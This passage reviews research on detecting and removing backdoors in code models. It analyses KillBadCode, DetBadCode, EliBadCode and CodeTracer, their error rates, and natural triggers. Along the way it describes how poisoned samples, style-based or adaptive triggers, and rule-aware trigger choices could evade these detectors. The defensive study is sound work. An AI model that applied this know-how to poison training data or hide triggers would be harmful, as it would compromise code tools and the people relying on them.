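They tried thresholds from 1 to 5. The false-positive rate fell as the threshold rose, but above 3 the filter began to drop real triggers and recall fell sharply. The default of 3 is therefore the highest threshold that avoided this drop in their tests, and a smaller attack might need a lower one. By the formula above, a trigger that occurs once in each of n poisoned samples and nowhere else has a Z-score of √n, so it can't reach 3 with fewer than nine poisoned samples. With 20 poisoned samples, it reaches 3 only if it occurs at most 24 times in clean code.

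### The removability filter

Candidates that pass the label filter can still occur in clean functions. To spare some of those functions, DetBadCode checks whether each candidate could be taken out of the code without harm. It counts a token as removable if three conditions hold:

1. Removing the token leaves the meaning unchanged. For names, DetBadCode uses a model such as CodeBERT to turn the name with and without the token into two vectors, and checks that they point in nearly the same direction.
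2. The code still parses.
3. If the token belongs to a larger structure, such as a statement, the code still compiles without that whole structure.

DetBadCode keeps a function only if none of the candidates in it is removable. A single removable candidate is enough to discard it.

The name `get_credential_rb` means much the same as `get_credential`, so `rb` can be removed from it. In `open(path, "rb")`, the same token specifies how Python opens the file and isn't part of a name, so the filter should keep the function.

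That works only if DetBadCode checks each function separately. Yuan and colleagues describe it that way in their text, but their pseudocode uses the removability check to shorten the token list, then discards every sample containing a remaining token. Under the pseudocode, if `rb` were removable in just one function, DetBadCode would discard every function that opens a file in `rb` mode.

### Results

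Yuan and colleagues tested the filters on the three attacks that had caused the most false positives. Recall stayed at 100% in all 12 tests. Each cell gives the false-positive rate of KillBadCode, then that of DetBadCode:

| Attack | Defect detection | Clone detection | Code search | Code repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCode (mixed) | 5.18% → 2.31% | 11.98% → 3.27% | 1.38% → 1.38% | 1.44% → 1.44% |
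| BNC (grammar) | 14.88% → 2.04% | 12.39% → 4.52% | 4.69% → 3.99% | 2.67% → 2.02% |
| CodePoisoner (variable) | 23.43% → 14.41% | 15.58% → 11.34% | 20.31% → 14.02% | 3.77% → 2.46% |

The average over these 12 tests falls from 9.81% to 5.27%. If the filters changed nothing in the other eight tests, the average over all 20 would fall from 6.81% to 4.08%. The 8.30% in the DetBadCode abstract is the old figure for KillBadCode, so it understates how well the new method performs.

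The best result is for grammar-generated dead code on Devign, where the number of flagged clean functions falls from about 3,219 to 441. Poisoned functions then make up about a third of those flagged, up from 6%. For renamed variables, DetBadCode still flags about 3,118 clean Devign functions along with the 219 poisoned ones, so only about 7% of the flagged functions are poisoned.

To see how much each filter contributes, Yuan and colleagues removed them one at a time on two of the datasets:

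| Filters used | Devign, BadCode | Devign, BNC (grammar) | Devign, CodePoisoner | BigCloneBench, BadCode | BigCloneBench, BNC (grammar) | BigCloneBench, CodePoisoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.18% | 14.88% | 23.43% | 11.98% | 12.39% | 15.58% |
| Removability only | 5.18% | 12.31% | 21.79% | 11.98% | 11.07% | 14.53% |
| Label only | 2.65% | 7.77% | 17.79% | 3.27% | 5.82% | 12.34% |
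| Both | 2.13% | 2.04% | 14.41% | 3.27% | 4.52% | 11.34% |

The label filter accounts for most of the drop in false positives. The removability filter has little effect alone, but on Devign's grammar-generated dead code it lowers the false positive rate by another 5.73 percentage points when it runs after the label filter. This is probably because one removable candidate is enough to flag a function, and the label filter leaves fewer candidates, so more clean functions have no removable ones.

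Some of these figures are uncertain. The ablation table labels its BadCode columns as fixed BadCode, but their starting values are those of mixed BadCode. The table gives the final Devign figure as 2.13%, but the main results give 2.31%, which fits the printed average. In the text, Yuan and colleagues describe a fall from 3.81%, the original rate for fixed BadCode, to 2.31%. They also credit the label filter with cutting the Devign rates by 17.27% and 7.00%, but those percentages match the table's row for the removability filter. Their discussion of clone detection agrees with the table, so the row labels are probably right.

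### Benign tokens that pass, and triggers that don't

A benign token can lean towards one label for ordinary reasons. Devign's functions come from two projects, and if one has a larger share of defective functions, names used only in that project will lean towards the defective label. Suppose a project's prefix occurs once in each of 1,000 functions, 550 of them non-defective and 450 defective. Its Z-score is 3.2, so the label filter doesn't clear it. This kind of benign token is also the most likely to reach the top ten.

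In clone detection, each label belongs to a pair of functions, so one function can be counted many times. If a function appears in 50 non-clone pairs and 10 clone pairs, each of its unusual names gets a Z-score of about 5, even though all 60 pairs contain the same function.

The label filter can also drop tokens that the attacker planted. Suppose `print` occurs in 110 of the poisoned functions and in 2,000 clean ones split evenly between the labels, which gives it a Z-score of only 2.4. Dropping it doesn't reduce recall if a rarer trigger token flags the same poisoned samples, and it keeps a lot of clean code from being flagged. This may be why the rate for grammar-generated dead code fell so far without any loss of recall.

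With renamed variables, the remaining candidates may really be trigger tokens, such as `ret` from `ret_Val_`. These lean towards the target label, so the filter is right to keep them, however common they are in clean code. (DetBadCode also flagged 23.52% of clean Devign functions when a language model wrote triggers to suit their context.)

The removability filter should help here, because deleting `ret` from a variable called `ret` leaves no name. But many clean names also contain removable parts. Programmers add endings like `_tmp` and `_new`, and CodeBERT may well treat `getTimeBuffer` and `getBuffer` as nearly the same. In the ablation, using the removability filter alone makes no difference to the BadCode results on either dataset, even though `get_credential_rb` is a BadCode example. Most of the clean functions containing a BadCode candidate must therefore have had at least one candidate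 that looked removable.

The compilation check is also hard to apply to Devign, whose samples are single functions cut out of large C programs. Many wouldn't compile by themselves even before anything is removed. A parser can still check the syntax, but most statements, including important ones, can be deleted without causing a syntax error.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect rules could let poisoned samples through and that attackers could design triggers to evade the rules. For instance, an attacker who knows the rules could use the trigger as the whole name of a variable that the function needs.

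### Tasks without a label

The label filter's formula compares two labels, but code search and code repair have no labels. For search, the defender could compare functions whose descriptions contain "file" with the rest, but doesn't know that "file" is the attacker's target. Yuan and colleagues explain the filter using defect labels and don't describe a version for the other two tasks.

The results suggest that it may have done little there. Mixed BadCode doesn't improve on search or repair, just as it doesn't on the other two datasets when only the removability filter runs. For grammar-generated dead code, the rate on search falls by 15%, close to the 11% and 17% falls on the other two datasets with the removability filter alone. Renamed variables don't fit this explanation, since their rates fall by about a third on both tasks, compared with 7% for the removability filter alone. An ablation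 on search and repair would help to explain this, but the published one covers only defect and clone detection.

### Relabelling the flagged samples

Sun and colleagues suggested another remedy in the KillBadCode paper. The defender trains a model on the filtered data, which should be free of the backdoor, and then uses it to predict a label for every flagged sample. The defender puts a sample back into the training data if the prediction matches its existing label, and discards it otherwise. Sun and colleagues write that they tried this on all four tasks and five attacks and that it lowered the false-positive rate, but they give no figures.

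The method depends on the model being accurate, and on Devign it isn't. After filtering out fixed BadCode, CodeBERT's accuracy was 62%, and it gave the attacker's label to 26.99% of inputs with a trigger simply by mistake. If it did equally well on the flagged samples, the results would be roughly these:

| Devign attack | Clean samples flagged | Clean samples returned | Poisoned samples returned |
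|---|---|---|---|
| BadCode (fixed) | 824 | 511 | 59 of 219 |
| CodePoisoner (variable) | 5,069 | 3,141 | 106 of 219 |

For fixed BadCode, the false-positive rate would fall from 3.81% to about 1.4%, but recall would also fall, from 100% to 73%. Wang and colleagues planted working backdoors with 20 poisoned samples, so returning 59 poisoned samples could easily restore the attack. The estimate is also optimistic because it assumes that every poisoned function was originally defective. The model would agree with the attacker's label more often for functions that were originally non-defective.

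Relabelling should work better for clone detection, where the model is nearly always right. Even there, its mistakes on inputs with a trigger would return 14 to 60 of the 901 poisoned samples, depending on the attack. For code repair, a model seldom reproduces a programmer's fix exactly, so the defender would need a looser test of agreement.

### Recovering the trigger from a trained model

Relabelling uses a model that should be clean. Trigger inversion starts from a suspect model and searches for a sequence of tokens that makes it give the attacker's output. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding*, developed a version for code called EliBadCode. It works as follows:

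1. Remove from the model's vocabulary every token that couldn't be part of a name in the programming language. For CodeBERT and Java, this cuts 50,265 tokens to 15,838.
2. In each of a few dozen clean samples, mask one name at a time and find the name whose removal changes the model's loss (its prediction error) least.
3. Put five random tokens in that position. Use the model's gradients to find promising replacements, try 64 single-token swaps, keep the best one, and repeat up to 100 times.
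4. Do this for every possible label. If one label is much easier to reach than the others, treat the model as backdoored and that label as the target.
5. Remove each of the five tokens in turn, and keep only those whose removal changes the loss by more than 0.15.
6. Add the recovered trigger to some clean samples, keep their correct labels, and retrain the model's last layer on them.

The second step makes the search less likely to settle on a string that changes the output but isn't the planted trigger. In one defective function, the meaningless name `evalCodeoOpenraught` made a backdoored model answer "non-defective" only at certain positions, while the planted trigger `testo_init` worked at every position. This is only one function, but it suggests that trying each flagged token in several places would improve the insertion test.

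EliBadCode's fifth step removes benign tokens, which it calls "noise tokens", from the recovered trigger. Without this step, the repaired CodeBERT model's accuracy was 54.92% on test functions containing these tokens and 60.98% on the whole test set. With it, both scores stayed close to those of the original model. There is no comparable figure for the effect of leaving benign tokens on KillBadCode's lists.

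On defect detection, EliBadCode lowered BadCode's average attack success rate from 99.76% to 2.64%. The loss of accuracy is 0.01% in the abstract but averages 1.2 percentage points in the results table, so the abstract's figure was probably meant as the fraction 0.01, which is 1%.

Some of the attack success rates are suspiciously low. After EliBadCode removed the CodePoisoner backdoor from CodeBERT, the model labelled only 0.24% of defective functions with the trigger "non-defective", even though it classifies only 62.57% of ordinary test functions correctly. In the KillBadCode tests, models that had never had a backdoor gave the attacker's label to between 21% and 46% of inputs with a trigger. The repaired CodeBERT probably still reacts to the trigger, but now treats it as a sign that the code is defective.

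The recovered trigger also only approximates the real one, `testo_init`. Matching that ten-character string took six single-character edits in the defect detector and five in the clone detector. The approximation is close enough to repair the model, but a defender who searched the training data for the recovered string might find nothing.

### Starting from a bad completion

Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, start later still, after a backdoored code-completion model has produced an unsafe completion and a user has reported it. Their system, CodeTracer, searches for the training files that caused the model to write it.

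In one example, the completion reads an HTML template from a file and renders it with the Python library jinja2 in a way that could let an attacker run code. It imports the library under the name `alias` to disguise this. CodeTracer uses a large language model (GPT-4.1 by default) to describe the unsafe behaviour in a structured form that doesn't depend on names or disguises. It then splits every training file into functions, uses vectors from a code model to compare each function with the bad completion, and keeps the 500 files with the closest matches. The language model then checks each of these files for the same unsafe behaviour.

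CodeTracer doesn't look for the trigger at all. It matches the harmful output, which a pre-training detector has never seen.

The tests used 80,000 clean Python files and usually 20 poisoned ones, and covered eight attacks and three kinds of unsafe code. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files and wrongly flagged 25 to 72 clean ones (0.03% to 0.09%). Because so few files were poisoned, more than half of the flagged files were still clean.

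The limit of 500 files accounts for much of the low false-positive rate. Even if the language model had answered "yes" every time, the rate would have been only about 0.6%. The model wrongly flagged roughly 5% to 15% of the clean files it checked. Some of these probably contain the unsafe code, written by programmers who didn't know it was unsafe. If so, the model identified the behaviour correctly and was mistaken only about its origin.

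Gao and colleagues also checked whether the flagged files mattered by removing them from the training data. This cut the attacks' success rate from between 17% and 89% of the targeted prompts to 3% or less. The drop is good evidence that the poisoned files among them caused the behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the clean files removed with them contributed.

### Why the error rates aren't comparable

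| Method | What the defender needs | What counts as a false positive | Reported false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| KillBadCode | Suspect data and clean snippets | A clean sample | 0.53% to 23.43% |
| DetBadCode | The same, plus labels for the label filter | A clean sample | 1.38% to 14.41% |
| EliBadCode | Full access to a trained model, and clean labeled samples | A clean model | 0 of 6 |
| CodeTracer | The training data, a reported bad completion and a large language model | A clean file | 25 to 72 of 80,000 |

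EliBadCode's result is a count of models, based on only six clean ones. A method that wrongly flagged a third of clean models as backdoored would still have about a 9% chance of getting all six right. DBS, an older inversion method built for English text, wrongly flagged half the clean models.

CodeTracer counts false positives in files, while KillBadCode counts them in functions. At its usual false positive rate of 6.81%, KillBadCode would wrongly flag about 5,400 of 80,000 files, compared with an average of 44 for CodeTracer. KillBadCode's rate would probably be higher on files, because a whole file has more tokens than a function. But CodeTracer starts with an example of the attack's output, whereas KillBadCode has to choose among all the samples without knowing what the attacker wants. CodeTracer also depends on someone noticing that output and reporting it honestly, and other users may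 have accepted the same code by then.

Running both on the same files would show how strong that example is as evidence. Gao and colleagues compared CodeTracer with 16 other methods, but not with KillBadCode or DetBadCode.

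## Triggers that look like ordinary code, and tests by other teams

An attacker who knows how KillBadCode works could choose a trigger that ordinary programs already contain. Such a trigger would be predictable under the n-gram model, so it would probably stay out of the top ten suspicious tokens. Yuan and colleagues reply that it would also make a weak backdoor.

### A very common token makes a weak trigger

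They tested this on code search by planting either `get` or `rb`. The token `get` occurs in 61.48% of the Python functions in CodeSearchNet. As expected, it disturbed the code less than `rb` did, but it barely worked as a trigger:

| Trigger | Perplexity score | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|---|
| `get` | 2.49 | 52.14% |
| `rb` | 3.34 | 4.71% |

The attacker wants snippets carrying the trigger to have a low rank, which puts them near the top of the search results. They moved close to the top when the trigger was `rb` but stayed in the middle when it was `get`. Snippets with `rb` had an average rank of 46.27% in a model without a backdoor, so planting `get` seems to have had no effect.

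Yuan and colleagues' explanation is that a common token is already linked to many different outputs. About 155,000 of the 251,820 training functions contain `get`, and at the usual poisoning rate of 1% the attacker alters only 2,518. Fewer than 2% of the functions containing `get` would be poisoned, and the rest would have descriptions on many subjects, so the model would be unlikely to associate `get` with "file".

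This is convincing for `get`, but few tokens are that common. The experiment compares one extremely common token with a rare one, so it doesn't show how common a token can be before it stops working.

### Rare patterns made of common tokens

The argument also treats naturalness as a property of single tokens. The planted statement `if (rand() < 0) print("fail");` consists largely of common tokens, yet it produced backdoors that worked on 100% of inputs in defect detection. The pattern has to be rare, but its individual tokens don't, because the model can learn the pattern as a whole.

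*Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies triggers that replace ordinary code with equivalent but less common code. Among clean C samples from The Stack, a very large public code collection, 54.20% use the short form `num += 1` or similar, and 3.41% use the long form `num = num + 1`, although every token in the long form is common.

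By their account, patterns with a prevalence below 10% are rare enough to work as triggers, while those above 20% are ineffective because the model sees them too often with normal outputs. This agrees with the result for `get`, whose prevalence is far above 20%. But it still leaves many rarer patterns that could work as triggers. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the style triggers often succeeded on more than 93% of inputs.

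The 10% limit is rough. Ye and colleagues sort patterns into three groups (below 1%, 1% to 20%, and above 20%), but they set the limit inside the second group and don't say what to expect between 10% and 20%. Their list of chosen triggers also describes BigCloneBench as C++ and Bugs2Fix as Python, although both contain Java, which makes it hard to check whether each trigger was rare in the right language.

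KillBadCode is poorly suited to this kind of trigger because the tokens follow one another normally, as in the planted `if` statement in the ONION example. Deleting the second `num` from `num = num + 1` leaves broken code, which is usually less predictable, so `num` would probably get no gain.

Even if one of these tokens reached the list, it would be useless as a marker, because discarding every function that contains `=` or `+` would remove most of the corpus. A defender who knew the whole pattern could do much better, because discarding every sample with the long form would remove only about 3.41% of the clean code. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the precision would be about 23%, similar to KillBadCode's 21% for fixed BadCode on Devign. But KillBadCode scores and lists single tokens, so it cannot identify a pattern.

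Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that DetBadCode may be less effective against attacks that add no trigger tokens, such as those that change coding style or restructure a whole program. They call this an open problem.

One possible defence is to rewrite all the training code in a standard style. Ye and colleagues found that rewriting the code with a language model disrupted 63.45% of the style triggers on average, compared with more than 97.03% for older kinds of trigger. They say enforcing a single style can work but is impractical.

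Yuan and colleagues also concede that their detector looks for triggers in code, not in comments, and they suggest combining it with defences built for ordinary language. Running the same test on comments would probably work badly. English is much less predictable than code under an n-gram model, so ordinary words from comments could fill the list of ten.

### The authors' tests on triggers that suit their context

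To see how KillBadCode copes with an attacker who tries to avoid it, Yuan and colleagues report tests with two attacks that choose triggers to fit the surrounding code. They call these MixUp and BadCode-PPL. The last two columns estimate how many poisoned samples KillBadCode missed, assuming the usual poisoning rate of 1%:

| Task | MixUp: recall | MixUp: false positives | BadCode-PPL: recall | BadCode-PPL: false positives | MixUp: missed | BadCode-PPL: missed |
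|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 95.67% | 9.15% | 96.55% | 12.23% | 9 | 8 |
| Clone detection | 100% | 5.32% | 93.64% | 7.45% | 0 | 57 |
| Code search | 94.06% | 5.99% | 94.31% | 6.32% | 150 | 143 |
| Code repair | 96.19% | 1.12% | 95.23% | 2.17% | 18 | 22 |
| Average | 96.48% | 5.40% | 94.93% | 7.05% | | |

These scores are good, but recall is no longer perfect, as it was in the standard tests. Whether they are good enough depends on whether the missed samples can still plant a backdoor. On code search, about 150 poisoned samples survive filtering, far more than the 20 that were enough for Wang and colleagues' backdoor. Attack success rates after filtering would settle the question, but Yuan and colleagues don't report them for these two attacks.

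The poisoned samples that detection misses could be especially harmful if they share a trigger. BadCode-PPL draws its triggers from the same five tokens as mixed BadCode. If one of those tokens appears in only 6% of the poisoned samples, its total could be too low to make the list of suspicious tokens, and nearly all the missed samples would contain it. The model could then learn a backdoor for that one token.

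On clone detection, the false-positive rate was 11.98% for mixed BadCode but 7.45% for BadCode-PPL. Both use the same trigger tokens, so perhaps one that is common in clean code was missing from the list of suspicious tokens for BadCode-PPL, which would have reduced false positives. The lower recall would fit that explanation.

Neither attack tests the detector very hard, however. Both use CodeBERT to measure naturalness, while KillBadCode uses a 4-gram model. The earlier token scores showed that `rb` barely affects CodeBERT's score, so a trigger that looks natural by CodeBERT's score can still stand out under the 4-gram model. BadCode-PPL also keeps repeating a few tokens, and adding up the gains is a good way to find repeated tokens. A stricter test would use an attack that measures naturalness with the same kind of model as the detector.

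DetBadCode did worse on triggers written by a language model. On Devign, it flagged 94.22% of the poisoned samples and 23.52% of the clean ones. At a poisoning rate of 1%, it would flag about 206 poisoned functions and 5,089 clean ones, a precision of 4%. Yuan and colleagues attribute the false positives to the ordinary, context-related tokens in these triggers. They still describe the method as stable, which overstates its performance, since it discards nearly a quarter of the clean code.

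The same table gives an attack success rate of 97.66% but doesn't make clear whether the model was trained on the unfiltered or the filtered data. If the data was unfiltered, the rate shows only that the attack works on an undefended model. If it was filtered, the defence failed, because the 13 or so poisoned samples that DetBadCode missed were enough to keep the backdoor working.

The caption refers to training on the "attack dataset", which suggests that the figure comes from before filtering. The model's accuracy of 61.42% doesn't confirm or rule this out, because filtering hardly changed accuracy in the main Devign tests.

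### Another team's test of KillBadCode

In *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation*, Chang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran KillBadCode on two kinds of dead code and two attacks with adaptive triggers, which rename variables to suit each sample. They used three Python datasets, and the two tasks were predicting a function's name and summarising what it does.

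They report recall and F1 scores but no false-positive rates. These can be estimated from the poisoning rate p, which was 5% by default. If R is the recall, the precision is

P = (F1 × R) / (2R − F1),

and the false-positive rate is

F = pR(1 − P) / ((1 − p)P).

For example, with fixed dead code in the CodeSearchNet naming task, recall was 100% and the F1 score was 45.13%. That gives a precision of 29% and a false-positive rate of about 13%. This table shows the lowest and highest values over the six combinations of dataset and task:

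| Trigger | Recall | F1 score | Estimated false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead code (fixed) | 99.99% to 100% | 35.28% to 45.13% | 13% to 19% |
| Dead code (grammar) | 99.99% to 100% | 34.85% to 43.87% | 13% to 20% |
| Adaptive (earlier attack) | 22.73% to 29.30% | 10.54% to 15.60% | 13% to 16% |
| Adaptive (new attack) | 18.45% to 23.97% | 6.92% to 13.28% | 12% to 22% |

A different team, working on different tasks, also found that KillBadCode catches practically every sample with a dead-code trigger, which supports the original finding on recall.

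The false-positive rates look much higher than in the original tests, where the rate was 3.10% for fixed dead code on CodeSearchNet. The higher poisoning rate probably doesn't explain this, since it made little difference in the code-repair tests. A different reference set or tokenizer could explain more of the gap.

KillBadCode missed more than 70% of the samples poisoned with adaptive triggers in every test. Its recall on the new attack was also close to its estimated false-positive rate, so it did little better than discarding samples at random. When the task was to summarise CodeSearchNet functions, it flagged 18.45% of the poisoned samples and an estimated 22% of the clean ones.

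These estimates depend heavily on the poisoning rate. If the F1 scores came from corpora with 1% poisoning, the false-positive rates for dead code would be about 2.5% to 4%, close to those in the original tests. The rates for the new adaptive attack would fall to between 2% and 4%, well below the detector's recall on that attack. Chang and colleagues do not indicate that they changed their default poisoning rate of 5% for this table, but publishing the false-positive rates would have removed the doubt. The estimates are also less exact because the F1 scores are averages over several versions of each attack.

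The low recall doesn't depend on this calculation. It also doesn't come from an unusually weak baseline, since KillBadCode still had higher recall than the other two defences compared, spectral signatures and ONION, which caught at most 46% of the samples with dead code and at most 16% of those with adaptive triggers. But Chang and colleagues were presenting one of these attacks, so they had an interest in showing that it evades detection. KillBadCode's designers likewise had an interest in showing that their defence works.

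Recall was about 95% in one set of tests on context-aware triggers and about 20% in the other, most likely because of how often the triggers repeat. BadCode-PPL has five trigger tokens, so each one can build up a large total. Names that vary from sample to sample divide the gains among many tokens, probably far more than a list of ten can hold.

If so, making a trigger look natural in its context matters less than making it vary. The MixUp result fits this only if MixUp kept choosing the same few words, and Yuan and colleagues don't say how many different words it produced.

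### Triggers that nobody planted

A model can also respond to triggers when nobody has poisoned its training data. Chen and colleagues use the term "natural backdoors" for names that push a normally trained model towards a particular output, much as a planted trigger would.

In one example, a Python snippet contains a secret key written directly into the code, which is a security risk. A clean CodeBERT model ranked the snippet sixth for the query "Read credentials from file". When Chen and colleagues renamed the variable `path` to `filename`, the snippet rose to second.

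The likely cause is that programmers often use `filename` in functions whose descriptions mention files, so the model learns to treat the name as evidence that a function is about files. The token's association with "file" was 6.5 standard deviations above the average for all tokens. How the model was trained seems to matter less. Chen and colleagues changed seven settings one at a time, including the batch size and learning rate, and the success rate of a natural trigger in defect detection stayed at around 40%.

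Natural triggers are weaker than planted ones, which succeed nearly every time. Chen and colleagues searched for natural triggers in clean models, using the search method from EliBadCode. In defect detection, the names they found changed between 2.84% and 73.82% of predictions, depending on the model and the target label. For summaries, the range was about 1% to 22%. They conclude that natural backdoors are widespread, but a name that works only 1% of the time can hardly be called a backdoor.

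Some of the triggers aren't very natural either. One that made CodeBERT call a defective function non-defective was `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice`. The word `Choice` doesn't occur anywhere in Devign, so that part of the name can't reflect a pattern in the data. The trigger may just be an odd string that confuses the model. `filename` is a much better example.

The study also tested whether filtering the clean training data with KillBadCode would weaken these triggers. Several of its authors worked on KillBadCode, so this isn't an independent evaluation. Each cell gives the result without filtering, then with it:

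| Task and measure | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection, attack success | 37.7% → 43.6% | 6.4% → 4.3% | 68.1% → 62.5% |
| Code summaries, attack success | 8.3% → 9.0% | 16.0% → 9.4% | 3.0% → 7.8% |
| Code repair, attack success | 5.9% → 2.8% | 3.1% → 2.3% | 2.3% → 2.0% |
| Code search, average normalised rank | 27.2% → 33.6% | 28.1% → 33.2% | 26.5% → 34.2% |

The attack success rate fell in six of the nine comparisons and rose in the other three. In code search, where a higher rank means a weaker attack, the triggers became weaker in all three models.

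KillBadCode may not have caused that improvement. Activation clustering, which chooses samples differently, raised the average rank from 27.3% to 32.4%, and KillBadCode raised it to 33.7%. The researchers had found the triggers by searching the original models, so any newly trained model might respond to them less. Retraining on the full dataset without a defence would show how much of the change comes from retraining alone.

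KillBadCode probably would not remove a trigger like `filename`. The token is so common in CodeSearchNet that about 73 functions in a random reference set of 2,000 would contain it. The n-gram model would be trained on it in many ordinary contexts and would seldom assign it a low probability. KillBadCode would list ten other tokens instead, and discarding the functions that contain them would leave most of the link between `filename` and "file" in place.

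So an ordinary token can influence a model the way a trigger does, and an unusual token may not be a trigger. Checking for a link to the target, as DetBadCode's label filter does, wouldn't separate `filename` from a planted token, because `filename` has such a link too. If a detector listed `filename` as suspicious, the defender would lose 9,218 clean functions, most of them good examples of how to work with files.

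Chen and colleagues had more success when they retrained the model to stop responding to the natural triggers they had found, as EliBadCode does with planted triggers. This lowered the average attack success rate in defect detection from 37.4% to about 3%, and raised the average rank in code search to 48.7%, close to the middle of the list. The retraining protects only against triggers that the search has already found, and their improved search later found more.
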